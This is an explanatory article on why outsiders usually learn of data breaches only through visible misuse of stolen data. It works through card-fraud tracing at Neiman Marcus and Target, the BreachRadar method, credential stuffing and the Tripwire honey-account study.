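# Why outside breach notification depends on visible misuse of stolen data

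## How breaches come to light, and what downstream misuse means

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Data Breaches* (2019) defines a data breach as any unauthorised or unintentional exposure, disclosure or loss of an organisation's sensitive information, which includes a lost laptop as well as a hack. When data is stolen, whether anyone notices depends largely on what the thief took. A stolen card number is worth nothing until somebody spends with it or sells it to somebody who will, and the spending leaves a charge that the cardholder and the bank can both see. A stolen secret, such as a negotiating position or the design of a turbine blade, can help a thief who never shows it to anyone, and the owner still has the original, so nothing is missing.

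Many organisations learn of a breach from somebody else, perhaps in part because the stolen data turned up where an outsider could see it. If outsiders mainly find out this way, they will not notice a thief who uses the data in private, and perhaps only an intelligence agency or the victim's own monitoring could reveal the theft. Whether this is true depends on the data, the thief, and what counts as finding out.

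### Who tells the victim

*Self-detection* means that the victim finds the breach through its own staff or systems, for example when a security appliance raises an alert or an employee reports something odd. *External notification* means that the victim first learns of the breach from an outside party other than the attacker, such as the police, a security company, a business partner or a CERT (a computer emergency response team, which many countries run to handle incidents). In *adversary notification*, the attacker tells the victim, usually with a ransom demand. The category depends on how the victim first learns of the breach, so a company that takes a call from the police on Monday and finds the malware itself on Tuesday counts as externally notified.

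*M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the targeted attacks that Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The victim found the evidence itself in 52% of them, an outside entity notified the victim in 34%, and the attacker did so in 14%. Mandiant's clients may not resemble breached organisations in general. Mandiant does not separate notices prompted by misuse of stolen data from other notices, so the 34% figure alone cannot prove that outside notice depends on misuse.

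STIX, a standard format that security teams use to exchange information about threats, includes *DiscoveryMethodVocab 2.0*, a list of labels for how an incident came to light. It has separate labels for external fraud detection, law enforcement, an affected customer or partner, an unrelated third party, and disclosure by the attacker, through public boasting or private blackmail. An investigator who used them could at least separate out the cases that surfaced through fraud patterns. Most of the labels, though, record who reported the incident but not what that party had seen. The police may call because they traced a fraud to the company, or because they seized a server and found the company's files on it, and "Law Enforcement" fits both. To count the notices that misuse prompted, someone would have to go back through the case files and find out why each party made contact.

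For years Mandiant's headline figures divided breach discoveries into "internal" and "external", and counted the attacker's own announcements as external. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) gives 57% external for 2024, which is 43% from outside entities plus 14% from attackers. On that count the external share was 94% in 2011, 38% in 2017, 63% in 2022 and 48% in 2025. The 63% therefore includes victims who learned of the breach from a ransom note, as well as those warned by police, partners and security companies. The swings are too large to attribute to any one cause. The mix of attackers in a firm's caseload changes from year to year, and the quality of its clients' monitoring presumably does too.

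*Dwell time* is the number of days from an intrusion to its detection. Mandiant found a median of 14 days across all of its 2025 cases, up from 11 the year before. The median was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion, 7 when the attacker announced it, and about 25 when an outside party reported it. Extortionists want their money soon, as Mandiant had pointed out a year earlier, while an outside party has to come across evidence of the intrusion, work out whom it affects and contact them.

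Other studies give very different numbers. According to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), organisations in IBM's 2026 study took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. That figure is not directly comparable with Mandiant's because it includes containment time, is an average rather than a median, and covers a different set of victims.

These figures all cover only breaches that somebody discovered, and this limitation matters more here than the differences between the figures. A theft that nobody detects has no recorded dwell time and is not counted in the 52, 34 and 14 percent. If quiet thefts stay undiscovered more often than noisy ones, which seems likely, they are under-represented in this data.

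### Misuse inside and outside the victim's systems

*Downstream misuse* is the use of stolen data after the theft and outside the victim's systems. In many of the 2025 investigations that turned up data theft, Mandiant found that the thieves had targeted credentials and information about the network, which help an intruder stay in and reach more machines. Using the data this way isn't downstream misuse, because it happens on the victim's own network, where usually only the victim can watch. Mandiant also found thieves who took personal information and then used it in fraudulent phone calls. That can be downstream misuse, because the person who answers may wonder how the caller knew so much.

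The definition also excludes encryption by ransomware, since the attacker locks the files in place, but it includes threats to publish copies of those files.

GAO lists several ways criminals use personal information: opening accounts in another person's name, charging existing accounts, claiming false tax refunds, redirecting benefit payments and obtaining medical treatment as somebody else. Each of these involves an institution that keeps records, and most give someone a reason to complain. GAO lists espionage by foreign states as a separate harm. In those cases, the person whose data was taken may have nothing to complain about, or at least nothing that appears on an account statement.

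GAO also warns that criminals can use stolen information for years after a breach, so a victim that sees no fraud in the first six months has only weak evidence that none will follow.

### Four steps from misuse to notice

For downstream misuse to end in an external notification, four things have to happen in order.

1. **The data is used.** The thief, or somebody who bought from the thief, does something with it outside the victim's systems.
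2. **An outsider sees the use.** Seeing means recognising that something is wrong. If a fraudulent charge passes for one of the cardholder's own, nobody has seen it in this sense.
3. **The outsider traces it to the victim.** A bank that spots a fraudulent charge knows that a thief has the card number, but the number could have leaked from any of the shops where the customer had paid.
4. **The outsider tells the victim.** It has to know whom to call and be willing and free to do so, and somebody at the other end has to take the call seriously.

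The card industry has a method for the third step, which led outsiders to the breach at the American retailer Target in 2013. Banks look for a common point of purchase (CPP), the merchant or processor where a group of cards had all been used legitimately before they were defrauded. Visa also requires that the accounts not be associated with a previously reported compromise. Otherwise, cards from an old breach could cast suspicion on any shop where their owners had shopped.

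The chance of a notice prompted by misuse is then a product:

P(notice prompted by misuse) = P(used) × P(seen, if used) × P(traced, if seen) × P(told, if traced)

This is the chain rule of probability. Each factor is conditional on the steps before it, so the steps need not be independent. No factor can exceed 1, so the product cannot exceed its smallest factor, and one factor near zero makes the whole product near zero.

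As an invented example, suppose there is a 0.9 probability that the thief uses the data, 0.8 that someone sees the misuse, 0.5 that someone traces it to the breach, and 0.9 that someone notifies the victim. The chance of a notice is then about 32%. If the thief uses the data somewhere private, so that the probability of anyone seeing the misuse falls to 0.01 and the others stay the same, the chance of a notice falls to 0.4%. Better tracing and more willing callers hardly help, because the chance would be only 1% even if the other three probabilities were 1.

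Quantity changes the second factor a great deal. Suppose banks recognise only one fraudulent charge in a hundred. Thieves who make a single charge will almost certainly get away with it, but if they make 500, and the chances are independent, the probability that a bank catches at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Quantity also helps with tracing, since one defrauded card has a long list of merchants in its history and a thousand defrauded cards may have only one in common. A thief who steals in bulk and has to use the data piece by piece therefore risks detection repeatedly, while someone who steals one document and reads it runs that risk at most once.

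The formula covers only notices prompted by misuse. A researcher who happens to find the attacker's server, or an intelligence service reading the attacker's messages, can warn a victim before anyone uses the stolen data. If outsiders often learn of thefts in these ways, the link between misuse and notice is weaker than it appears in the card example.

### What the thief wants

The first two steps depend on the thief's motive. A thief who wants money has to take the data to a bank, a shop or a buyer, so use is nearly certain and some of it happens in front of people who are looking for fraud. A thief who wants to pressure the victim makes sure the victim knows. A ransom demand goes straight to the victim and is an adversary notification, while a public listing of the stolen files shows them to everyone else too. A state that steals for intelligence will probably use the data, but in its own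 offices, and it has good reason to hide the use because a target who knows of the theft can change plans, passwords or people. Theft for industrial advantage falls in between. A company can use a stolen process inside its own factory for years before a product reaches the market, and even then an outsider who sees the product has to rule out that the company's engineers worked out the process themselves.

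Mandiant's investigators see a similar divide in how intruders behave before anyone finds them. Jurgen Kutscher, a vice president at the firm, writes in *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that criminal groups in 2025 sought immediate impact, while espionage groups sought extreme persistence, often on network equipment that ordinary security software does not cover. The median dwell time was 122 days in espionage cases and 14 days across all cases. According to the executive edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), financially motivated groups made up 41% of the clusters of hostile activity that the firm observed in 2025, down from 55% the year before, and espionage groups made up 16%, up from 8%.

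Two more of Mandiant's figures give a rough sense of how much data theft goes unannounced. The firm found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations, and extortion over stolen data in 16% (10% without encryption and 6% with it). That leaves 24% of cases, or 60% of those with known theft, in which no extortion over the data had followed by the time of the investigation. Not all of these thefts were necessarily silent, since some thieves may have been selling the data or using it for fraud, and investigators may have caught others before they made a demand.

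The 2015 breaches at the US Office of Personnel Management affected about 22 million people, and the agency offered them identity protection. GAO found that by the end of September 2018, about 3 million had used the services and roughly 61 had received an insurance payout, at an average of $1,800 per claim. Insurance claims are a poor measure of fraud, since most victims of card fraud get their money back from the bank and never file one. Still, such a small number of payouts is at least compatible with a thief who wanted the records for something other than fraud.

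### Model weights

The same reasoning applies to a newer kind of secret, the weights of an AI model such as the one behind a chatbot. These *model weights* are a very large collection of numbers stored in files. The developer produces them through training, a long and expensive computation that gradually adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable computers without repeating the training or having any further contact with the developer, and the developer's own copy still works as before.

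Copying a model's weights differs from *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers without access to its weights. Mandiant and its colleagues at Google count "distillation attacks" among the current threats to valuable AI models. Distillation requires a great many answers from the original model, and if those come through the developer's own service, the developer has a record of the questions. A thief with the weights can ask the stolen copy any number of questions on a machine that the developer cannot see. The thief would almost certainly use the model, since there is little other reason to take the files. Whether outsiders see that use depends on whether the thief keeps the model in house or lets other people talk to it.

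## Payment cards: how fraud patterns point to the breached merchant

The four steps fit together better for payment cards than for any other stolen data. The bank that sees a fraudulent charge also knows where else the customer used the card, and the card networks have a standing procedure for warning merchants. The main difficulty is tracing the leak to one merchant.

### From a disputed charge to a suspected merchant

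Suppose a customer finds a $400 charge from an electronics shop she has never visited. She calls the issuer, the bank that gave her the card, which refunds her and cancels the card. Her card number probably leaked somewhere else, so the issuer has to look for the source in the purchases she made herself.

Her history might list 40 merchants. To narrow them down, the issuer looks for a common point of purchase (CPP) by comparing her history with those of other cards that recently had the same kind of fraud. It analyzes fraud in shops and fraud online separately. In a 2016 guide for issuers, Visa recommends going back only 90 to 180 days, because older leads are harder to investigate.

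The guide also warns about popular merchants. If most of a bank's customers buy food at the same supermarket, most of its defrauded customers do too, whether or not the supermarket was breached. Visa recommends looking for cards that their owners rarely use. A card with only one purchase points to a single merchant, and a handful of such cards can be more useful than hundreds of frequently used ones.

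An issuer that suspects a merchant has been breached sends Visa a form covering at least 10 accounts with fraud, though Visa accepts fewer in cross-border cases and in countries where it handles few domestic payments. The form identifies the merchant and its acquirer, the bank that handles the merchant's card payments, so Visa knows whom to contact. It gives the dates of the first and last legitimate purchases, so investigators know which weeks to examine. It also records whether customers swiped their cards, inserted them or typed in the numbers, which helps investigators decide whether to start with the tills or the website. Visa doesn't review incomplete forms and asks issuers to report in weekly batches, so several days can pass after a bank suspects a merchant before Visa first looks at the report.

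Under the current version of Visa's *What To Do If Compromised*, in effect since 25 June 2026, Visa normally sends its formal messages about a suspected breach to the acquirer, which must then make the merchant investigate. Anyone with enough evidence to reasonably suspect a breach has three calendar days to report it to Visa, and three more to file an incident report. The account numbers at risk are also due within three days, and Visa can pass them on to the issuers.

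Visa may also require a forensic investigation by a firm that the card industry has approved, for example after fraud losses tied to issuers' CPP reports or a tip from the police. The merchant then has five business days to sign a contract and five more to produce a preliminary report. The firm must not have worked for the merchant in the past three years, and it sends its findings straight to Visa. Visa can charge the bank responsible up to $100,000 per incident for missing these deadlines, with lower starting amounts for small merchants. If new CPP reports keep arriving for the same merchant, Visa may conclude that the thief still has access.

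### Neiman Marcus: the chain from start to finish

The American department store chain Neiman Marcus went through an earlier version of this process in December 2013. Its chief information officer gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a day-by-day account in *Written Testimony of Michael R. Kingston* (Kingston, 2014).

On the evening of Friday 13 December, Neiman Marcus's payment processor passed on a warning from Visa, which had found fraud on an unknown number of cards whose owners might all have shopped at a few of the chain's stores. The processor had no card numbers to give. Neiman Marcus kept asking over the weekend but learned nothing more until Tuesday, when it received a list of 122 MasterCard accounts that customers had used at one store. Reports of 74 and 26 more cards followed that week, and a report of 2,185 came on 23 December.

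Forensic investigators started work on 20 December. They went through hundreds of thousands of files and logs but by 28 December still could not say whether there was a problem. Neiman Marcus hired a second firm the next day. On 1 January the first firm found signs of malware that could read card data at the tills, and by 6 January the investigators had worked out how it operated. The company disabled the malware and announced the breach on 10 January.

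The banks' fraud data pointed to the breached company 19 days before anyone found evidence inside it, even though specialists spent 12 of those days searching. The malware encrypted its output, deleted the file that had launched it and overwrote its own traces. Without the fraud reports, probably nobody would have searched that closely.

But the first warning came 150 days after the theft began and 44 days after it ended, as the malware had collected cards from 16 July to 30 October. The warning was based on CPP reports that listed about 2,400 cards, or 0.2% of the roughly 1.1 million different cards customers had used at the chain's stores in that period. The 1.1 million figure is an upper bound on the number stolen.

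Kingston called such analysis "tentative, not definitive". A CPP report cannot distinguish malware from a dishonest cashier, for example. Neiman Marcus also had some reason to doubt the early reports, since 222 cards was a tiny number compared with its millions of yearly transactions. Target had also just announced a far larger theft, and a card used at both chains could have been stolen at Target but traced to Neiman Marcus.

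### What is known about Target

Most of the dates in the Target case come from *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* by Mulligan (2014), the company's chief financial officer. He gave the date of the break-in at a second hearing in March 2014.

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Intruders enter Target's network |
| 27 November | The theft of card data begins |
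| 12 December | The US Justice Department notifies Target |
| 15 December | Target finds the malware and removes it from nearly all its tills |
| 18 December | Target disables the malware on about 25 remaining tills, and the press reports the breach |
| 19 December | Target confirms the breach publicly |

The thieves took about 40 million card accounts. The notice came 15 days after the theft began, compared with 150 days at Neiman Marcus. The size of the theft probably shortened the delay, since it gave banks and investigators far more stolen cards to notice.

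Target could have found the intruders itself. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff reported in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) that the company's FireEye intrusion detection system raised an urgent alert each time the thieves installed software for moving card data out of the network, on 30 November and twice more around midnight on 2 December. Target's Symantec antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The staff concluded that Target appeared not to have responded. They relied on press reports and outside analyses, mainly *Bloomberg Businessweek* for the alerts, rather than Target's own records. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Target*, add that administrators who did not know the FireEye system well had turned off some of its preventive functions.

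Mulligan later conceded to the Senate Commerce Committee, in *Senate Hearing 113-531*, that Target's systems had detected some of the intruders' activity and that its security staff had evaluated it. He said that Target logged more than a billion events on an average day, that software narrowed them to a few hundred, and that analysts opened dozens of cases. The FireEye alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought that analysts might have taken it for a false alarm. Still, the alert of 30 November came 12 days before the Justice Department's notice and two days before the stolen data began to leave the network.

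What led the Justice Department to Target is less clear. Mulligan said that officials notified the company of "suspicious activity involving payment cards used at Target stores", which doesn't reveal who had seen the activity or whether it was fraud, a sale of stolen cards or something else. The New York Times' *A Sneaky Path Into Target Customers' Wallets* (2014) is no more specific, stating that officials from the Secret Service and the Justice Department met Target employees to tell them of their suspicions.

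Banks had evidence against Target by the following week. On 18 December KrebsOnSecurity (2013), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that a card network had warned two large issuers about more than a million of their cards. Two days later, KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported that one large bank had bought hundreds of its own cards back from an online shop for stolen cards and found that customers had used every one at Target between 27 November and 15 December. But Krebs does not date that purchase, and the period ends three days after the Justice Department's notice. The bank had also suspected Target before it bought the cards. The bank's analysis confirms the breach, but Krebs's account does not show that this analysis prompted the notice. Given how the notice was worded, card fraud or card sales seem the most likely source, but an informant or a seized server would also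 fit the testimony.

Target itself saw little fraud. The day after its announcement, the company said it had heard of "very few" cases, according to Associated Press' *Target* (2013). In February Mulligan said that Target had found no fraud from the breach on its own store cards and very little on its Target-branded Visa card. The company was unlikely to see more, because fraudulent charges appear in the records of the banks that issued the cards, which the breached merchant can't see.

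### How much a shared merchant proves

A small bank in New England traced stolen cards to Target by buying some of them back. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the bank had issued a little over 120,000 cards, and customers had used nearly 6,000 of them, almost 5%, at Target during the theft. Krebs helped the bank search the same online shop, where nearly 100 of its cards were on sale, and the bank bought 20. One had already been cancelled, and customers had used all of the other 19 at Target between 29 November and 15 December.

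If Target had nothing to do with the theft and the 19 cards were a random sample of the bank's cards, each would have a 5% chance of having been used at Target in that period. When a share s of a bank's cards have been used at a merchant, the chance that n independently drawn cards have all been used there is sⁿ. For these 19 cards, the chance is 0.05^19, or about 2 × 10^-25, which rules out coincidence for practical purposes.

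If 60% of customers use a supermarket, the chance that all 19 cards were used there by coincidence is 0.6^19, or about 6 × 10^-5. With only 10 cards, the chance is 0.6^10, or about 0.006. Meeting Visa's minimum of 10 accounts is therefore strong evidence against an obscure shop but fairly weak evidence against a very popular one.

The cards were not a random sample. The bank chose from its more recently issued cards, and an unused card can't be stolen at a till, so the right comparison is with cards in active use. If only half of the bank's cards were active, the share would be 10% instead of 5%, and the chance would be 10^-19. Customers in one town also tend to use the same shops, so 19 cards may amount to far fewer independent observations. If they amounted to only four, the chance would be 0.05^4, or about 6 in a million. The conclusion about Target holds after these corrections, but a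 conclusion about the 60% supermarket might not, because 0.6^4 is 13%.

The online shop also made the bank's search easier by grouping its cards under code names, each standing for one breached merchant. The bank bought from a group that was already under suspicion. An issuer that starts from disputed charges has a mixture of cards from many thefts, so it can't expect any merchant to appear in all the purchase histories. It has to look for merchants that appear in more of them than expected.

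Looser tests of that kind raise false alarms, especially when a bank checks thousands of merchants at once. Suppose a bank flags any merchant that appears in the histories of at least three of 10 defrauded cards. A merchant that 5% of customers use will be flagged by chance about 1.15% of the time, so among 1,000 innocent merchants that popular, about 12 will be flagged. The bank with the 19 cards did not have this problem because Target had already announced the breach, so the bank had only one merchant to check.

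Banks usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as they check more merchants. To check 10,000 merchants and expect only 0.01 false alarms in total, a bank needs the chance of a false alarm to be about one in a million for each merchant. If 5% of customers shop at a merchant, five defrauded cards that were all used there are enough to meet that threshold, but if 60% of customers shop there, it takes 28.

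Each of these numbers is the chance of seeing the pattern if the merchant was not breached, which is different from the chance that the merchant was not breached given the pattern. Even when the number is very small, the breach may have happened at another company, such as the firm that processes the merchant's payments.

Some of the bank's recently issued cards had been used only at Target, so they were the kind of low-use cards that Visa recommends looking for. Each one is almost enough by itself to implicate Target, with no need to adjust for how popular the store is.

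### BreachRadar: spreading the blame

In practice, an issuer has many defrauded cards, stolen in different ways at different places, and no list of suspects. *BreachRadar* (Araujo, Almeida and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for this situation. Four of the five researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software.

An issuer can't reliably find the breached merchant by ranking merchants on either the number or the share of their cards that suffered fraud. Ranking by number puts the biggest retailers at the top because so many people shop there. Ranking by share puts tiny merchants at the top by chance. Three defrauded cards out of six is a higher share than 200 out of 600, but the 200 are much stronger evidence of a breach.

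BreachRadar deals with both problems. It assumes that a thief took each card's details at only one place, so each defrauded card has one unit of blame to divide among the places where its owner used it. Places that already look suspicious get more:

blame from card i on place j = p(j) / (sum of p over all the places where card i was used)

Here p(j) is the estimated probability that somebody compromised place j. The program computes it from the blame:

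p(j) = (α + blame received by j) / (α + β + number of cards used at j)

In effect, the program adds α defrauded and β undefrauded imaginary customers to every place. Araujo and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 15, so a place with no real customers starts at 0.2/15.2, or 1.3%. A merchant with three defrauded cards out of six can reach at most 3.2/21.2, or 15%, even if it gets all the blame for the fraud on those three. A merchant with 200 defrauded cards out of 600 can reach 33%.

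Each formula uses the other's result, so the program starts by splitting every card's blame equally. It then calculates the probabilities, uses them to divide the blame again, and repeats these two steps until the probabilities hardly change.

In an invented example, 10 cards have been used at a café, 100 at a supermarket and 10 at a garage. Fraud has appeared on five cards. Four of them were used at the café and the supermarket, and the fifth at the supermarket and the garage.

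The calculation starts by splitting the blame for each defrauded card equally between its two places. The café receives 4 × 0.5 = 2, so its probability is (0.2 + 2)/(0.2 + 15 + 10) = 2.2/25.2, or 8.7%. The supermarket receives 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, but it has 100 cards, so its probability is 2.7/115.2, or 2.3%. The garage's probability is 0.7/25.2, or 2.8%.

The next round divides each card's blame again, using the updated probabilities. For the four cards used at the café, the café gets 8.7/(8.7 + 2.3), or about 79%, of the blame, and the supermarket gets the other 21%. For the fifth card, the garage gets 54% and the supermarket 46%. The café's total rises to 3.15 and its probability to 13.3%, while the supermarket's probability falls to 1.3%. Further rounds continue in the same direction.

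| Place | Cards used there | Defrauded cards | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 10 | 4 | 8.7% | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.4% |
| Supermarket | 100 | 5 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Garage | 10 | 1 | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The supermarket has the most defrauded cards but the lowest probability, because the café is a better explanation for four of them. The garage's probability rises to 4.5% because of a single card. That card may have leaked somewhere else, such as from a lost wallet, but the formula always attributes the leak to a place in the card's history.

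These "probability" scores are more useful for ranking places, or for setting a cut-off, than as literal odds. If a thief copied all 1,000 cards at a shop but has used only 100 so far, the shop's score can't go above 100.2/1,015.2, or about 10%, even though the shop is certainly compromised.

Araujo and colleagues ran the program on two sets of real card records, each with over a billion transactions, about 400,000 cards and two million fraudulent transactions. They treated each payment terminal in each week as a separate place, so a terminal could be suspicious one week and clean another. Each set had at least 1.5 million such places.

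Nobody has a full list of compromised terminals, so the researchers tested BreachRadar on simulated compromises. They chose some places, marked each card used there as defrauded with a fixed probability, and checked whether BreachRadar found those places. When that probability was 10%, it achieved over 90% on both precision (the share of flagged places that were among those chosen) and recall (the share of chosen places that it flagged). It did clearly better than ranking places by their share of defrauded cards, and better than belief propagation, a standard method for spreading suspicion through a network. Belief propagation treats purchases at honest shops as evidence that a card is safe, but a thief can copy a card at one compromised shop however many honest shops it was used at.

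The planted thefts match the program's assumption that each card leaks at one place, which makes the test easier than real life. A harder version doubled the number of defrauded cards by adding random ones that had no planted source. Recall then fell to about 75% at a precision of 50%, so half of the flagged places were innocent. That is still useful for a bank deciding which cards to watch, but it would be a poor basis for accusing a merchant.

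The program also found real cases. It flagged vending machines where up to 80% of the cards had suffered fraud, which suggests that somebody had fitted a device to copy them. It also flagged several companies whose breaches later appeared in the news, such as the supermarket chain Schnucks. In some cases, the first news report came more than six months after the last transaction in the data. The researchers list these successes without a count of wrongly flagged merchants, so they show that the program can find real breaches but not how often it is right.

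The savings estimate is a better guide to its value for a bank. Over six weeks, replacing every card used at a place with a score above 10% would have saved more than $2 million after subtracting $10 for each new card, even though only 17% of the replaced cards would otherwise have been used for fraud.

### Breaches that card fraud does not reveal

Everything described above starts with fraud, so cardholders or their banks lose money before the breach is detected. Until someone misuses the stolen numbers, an issuer doesn't know which cards' purchase histories to compare. Banks can sometimes find their cards for sale before they are used for fraud, as the New England bank did, but selling stolen card numbers is also misuse.

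Ellen Richey, then Visa's chief enterprise risk officer, told the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2014 that only 2 to 5% of the accounts exposed in large breaches suffer fraud as a result. Visa had an interest in a low figure, and the figure partly reflects banks cancelling cards once they know of a breach. But if it is roughly right, the 10% fraud rate assumed in BreachRadar's test is at least twice that of a typical large breach.

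Low fraud rates make breaches at small merchants especially hard to detect. At a rate of 2 to 5%, an issuer needs 200 to 500 exposed cards from one merchant before it can expect the 10 defrauded accounts that Visa asks for. If the merchant's customers are spread evenly over 20 banks, the breach must expose 4,000 to 10,000 cards in total. A breached café with 1,000 customers might cause 20 to 50 cases of fraud, but each bank would see only one or two on average. BreachRadar has a lower threshold of five defrauded cards per place, and it could do better if a card network ran it on every bank's transactions. Even so, it would have excluded the café in the worked example, which had four defrauded cards.

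If banks look back only 180 days, a thief who waits a year before using stolen cards can keep the breached merchant out of their search. But newer batches sell for more, as the Senate Commerce Committee staff noted, because banks have had less time to find and cancel the cards. Thieves who steal cards for money therefore have a reason to act while the breach can still be traced.

Chip cards have changed where the fraud happens. The Target thieves copied data from magnetic stripes, which a criminal can write onto a counterfeit card. Richey described chip cards as nearly impossible to counterfeit, but said that fraud had moved online in countries where they were widespread. The theft of card data would be expected to move online too. Most online shops ask for the three-digit code printed on the back of the card, which the data stolen at Target did not include, as KrebsOnSecurity reported. A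 thief who wants to buy things online needs card numbers from somewhere that customers type in the code, such as another online shop's checkout page.

Richey was speaking in 2014, before most American shops accepted chips. Visa's 2026 rules are consistent with her account, but only weak evidence for it. Under the rules, a breached company should alert its online shopping cart supplier if that software is at fault, and checkout pages and website plug-ins are listed among the systems a thief may have reached. The rules also still list magnetic stripe data among the data that may be at risk, so Visa still plans for the older kind of theft. They don't give the number of cases of either kind.

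CPP analysis still works on online shops. BreachRadar flagged two online retailers whose customers' cards later suffered fraud. But online breaches are harder to trace. Visa warned in its 2016 guide that banks in some regions under-report online fraud, which leaves less evidence. Many small shops can also share one supplier of checkout software, so a thief who compromises the supplier takes a few cards from each shop. Each shop may then fall below the threshold, and the banks will find the common point only if they compare suppliers as well as merchants.

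Richey also promoted tokenization, in which the merchant receives a substitute number and never handles the real one. Thieves who steal only substitutes can buy little with them, which is good for cardholders, but tokenization would also remove the fraudulent charges that help companies discover other thefts. At Target, the investigation that began with payment cards also uncovered the theft of names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of up to 70 million people. Target confirmed that theft on 9 January 2014, four weeks after the notice about cards. If the thieves had taken only the personal details, banks would have had no fraudulent charges to trace.

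## Stolen passwords: how account takeovers and planted accounts reveal a breach

Stolen passwords can also lead to visible misuse, because a thief who gets into an account may spend its balance, send spam from it or lock the owner out. But the company that notices the hijacking usually isn't the one that lost the password, and it has no purchase history to help it find the company that did.

### How a password stolen from one site opens accounts on others

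*Credential stuffing* means trying usernames and passwords stolen from one site on other sites. Suppose a thief breaks into a small gaming forum and copies its table of users. The table probably lists each user's email address and a *hash* of their password, which is the output of a function that is impractical to reverse. The forum checks a login by hashing the password entered and comparing the result with the table. To recover the passwords, the thief uses a program that hashes millions of likely ones and looks for matches. The program soon finds "Website1" but may never find a random string of ten characters. If the forum stored its passwords in plain text, the thief can skip this step.

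The recovered pairs go into a "combo list", which criminals share or sell. Langlois is lead data scientist at the business arm of the telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of breaches. His *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing* describes how criminals use the list. Software tries each pair on a chosen site's login page, sending the attempts through proxies, which are intermediary computers that hide where the traffic comes from. It tries each account only once, so a rule that locks an account after five wrong guesses never takes effect.

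A stolen login works on any other site where the customer reused the password. Langlois examined passwords that malware had copied from infected devices and found that only 49% of the median user's saved passwords were distinct. People with infected devices may be more careless than average, but other data also suggests that reuse is common. Radwan and Zejnilovic's *Password reuse is rampant* reports that 41% of successful human logins in late 2024 used a leaked password. The data covers sites that use the free service of Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company where they work. Cloudflare's 2026 report puts the figure at 46%, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found*. These figures probably overstate reuse, since the 2024 analysis looked for the password alone in a database of leaks and would count a customer who chose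 "123456" even if nobody had ever stolen it from her.

Langlois also measured how common credential stuffing is, using the records of companies that handle logins for other organisations. It made up 19% of all login attempts on the median day and 44% on the worst day.

Intruders got in with stolen credentials in 22% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 study and 13% in its 2026 study. Security Point Break (2026) attributes part of the fall to a change in Verizon's method. The figures include passwords stolen by phishing, and they count break-ins at organisations rather than hijacked customer accounts.

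### Why a takeover rarely leads back to the breached site

Suppose an online clothing shop finds that criminals have hijacked 3,000 customer accounts. The shop can see the logins and the fraudulent orders, but a correct password looks the same wherever it leaked from.

A bank would compare the customers' purchase histories, but the shop has no list of the other sites where its customers have accounts, and the list may be long. *Countering financially-motivated malicious actors on the Internet*, DeBlasio's 2018 doctoral thesis at the University of California San Diego, cites research that found people have accounts on at least 25 sites. An invented customer might have 25 accounts and 12 passwords, roughly Langlois's median rate of reuse. If 11 of the passwords open one account each, the twelfth opens the other 14. When a thief uses the twelfth at the clothing shop, it could have been stolen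 from any of the other 13 sites, and the customer may not remember half of them.

One customer's list would not identify the breached site anyway. No network like Visa collects reports of hijacked accounts from shops, games companies and email providers, so nobody can notice that the victims had all registered at the same gaming forum. An email provider could perhaps work out some of the sites where its customers had registered from the welcome messages in their inboxes, but it would have to search their private mail.

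A list that mixes several thefts has no single source to find, and some passwords didn't leak from a website. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023) describes breached password databases as the largest source for credential stuffing. But Langlois writes that Verizon doesn't always know where the credentials in its cases came from, and that malware on users' devices and phishing are common sources. When malware copies a password from a customer's laptop, the shop has no breached site to warn.

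The shop also has less reason than a bank to look for the source. It can end its own problem by resetting the 3,000 passwords, but that doesn't protect the customers' accounts elsewhere.

In an investigation that the New York Attorney General reported in 2022, investigators spent several months watching online forums where criminals shared login details they had already tested, according to SC Magazine. They compiled credentials for more than 1.1 million accounts at 17 companies, including online retailers, restaurant chains and food delivery services. TechRadar's *New York warns over a million users of top websites* adds that the attacks were previously unknown and that the office alerted the companies. The misuse led to a warning, but it went to the companies where the passwords worked, which reveals little about where they first leaked. These companies can be victims too, as the genetic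 testing company 23andMe was in 2023, but the sites that lost the passwords may still not know about the breach.

### Tripwire: accounts that nobody should log in to

In 2017, DeBlasio and three colleagues at San Diego published Tripwire, a system for identifying which website a stolen password came from. They registered invented people on thousands of websites and gave each person an email address used on only one site. The email account and the website account had the same password. If anyone then logged in to the email account, the researchers inferred that the password had leaked from that site.

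A large email provider, which the researchers do not name, created the email accounts and sent the researchers records of successful logins. The provider did not know which account was paired with which website. A program visited the sites, looked for a registration form and filled it in with an invented name, address and date of birth.

The researchers used two kinds of password. The easy ones combined a seven-letter dictionary word with a digit, which a thief can guess from a hash. The hard ones were random strings of ten letters and digits, so a login with one suggested that the site stored passwords in plain text or with a weak hash, or that the thief had found a way around the hashing.

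Between 2014 and 2016 the program tried to register on 33,634 sites. Most attempts failed, often because the site wasn't in English or had no registration form. The researchers logged in to samples of the accounts by hand and estimated from the results that they had working accounts on about 2,300 sites.

By 1 February 2017, intruders had logged in to email accounts linked to 19 of those sites, or 0.8%. They had used a hard password for ten sites and only the easy one for eight. At the remaining site, the researchers had registered only an easy password. The 19 included an American startup with more than 45 million active customers.

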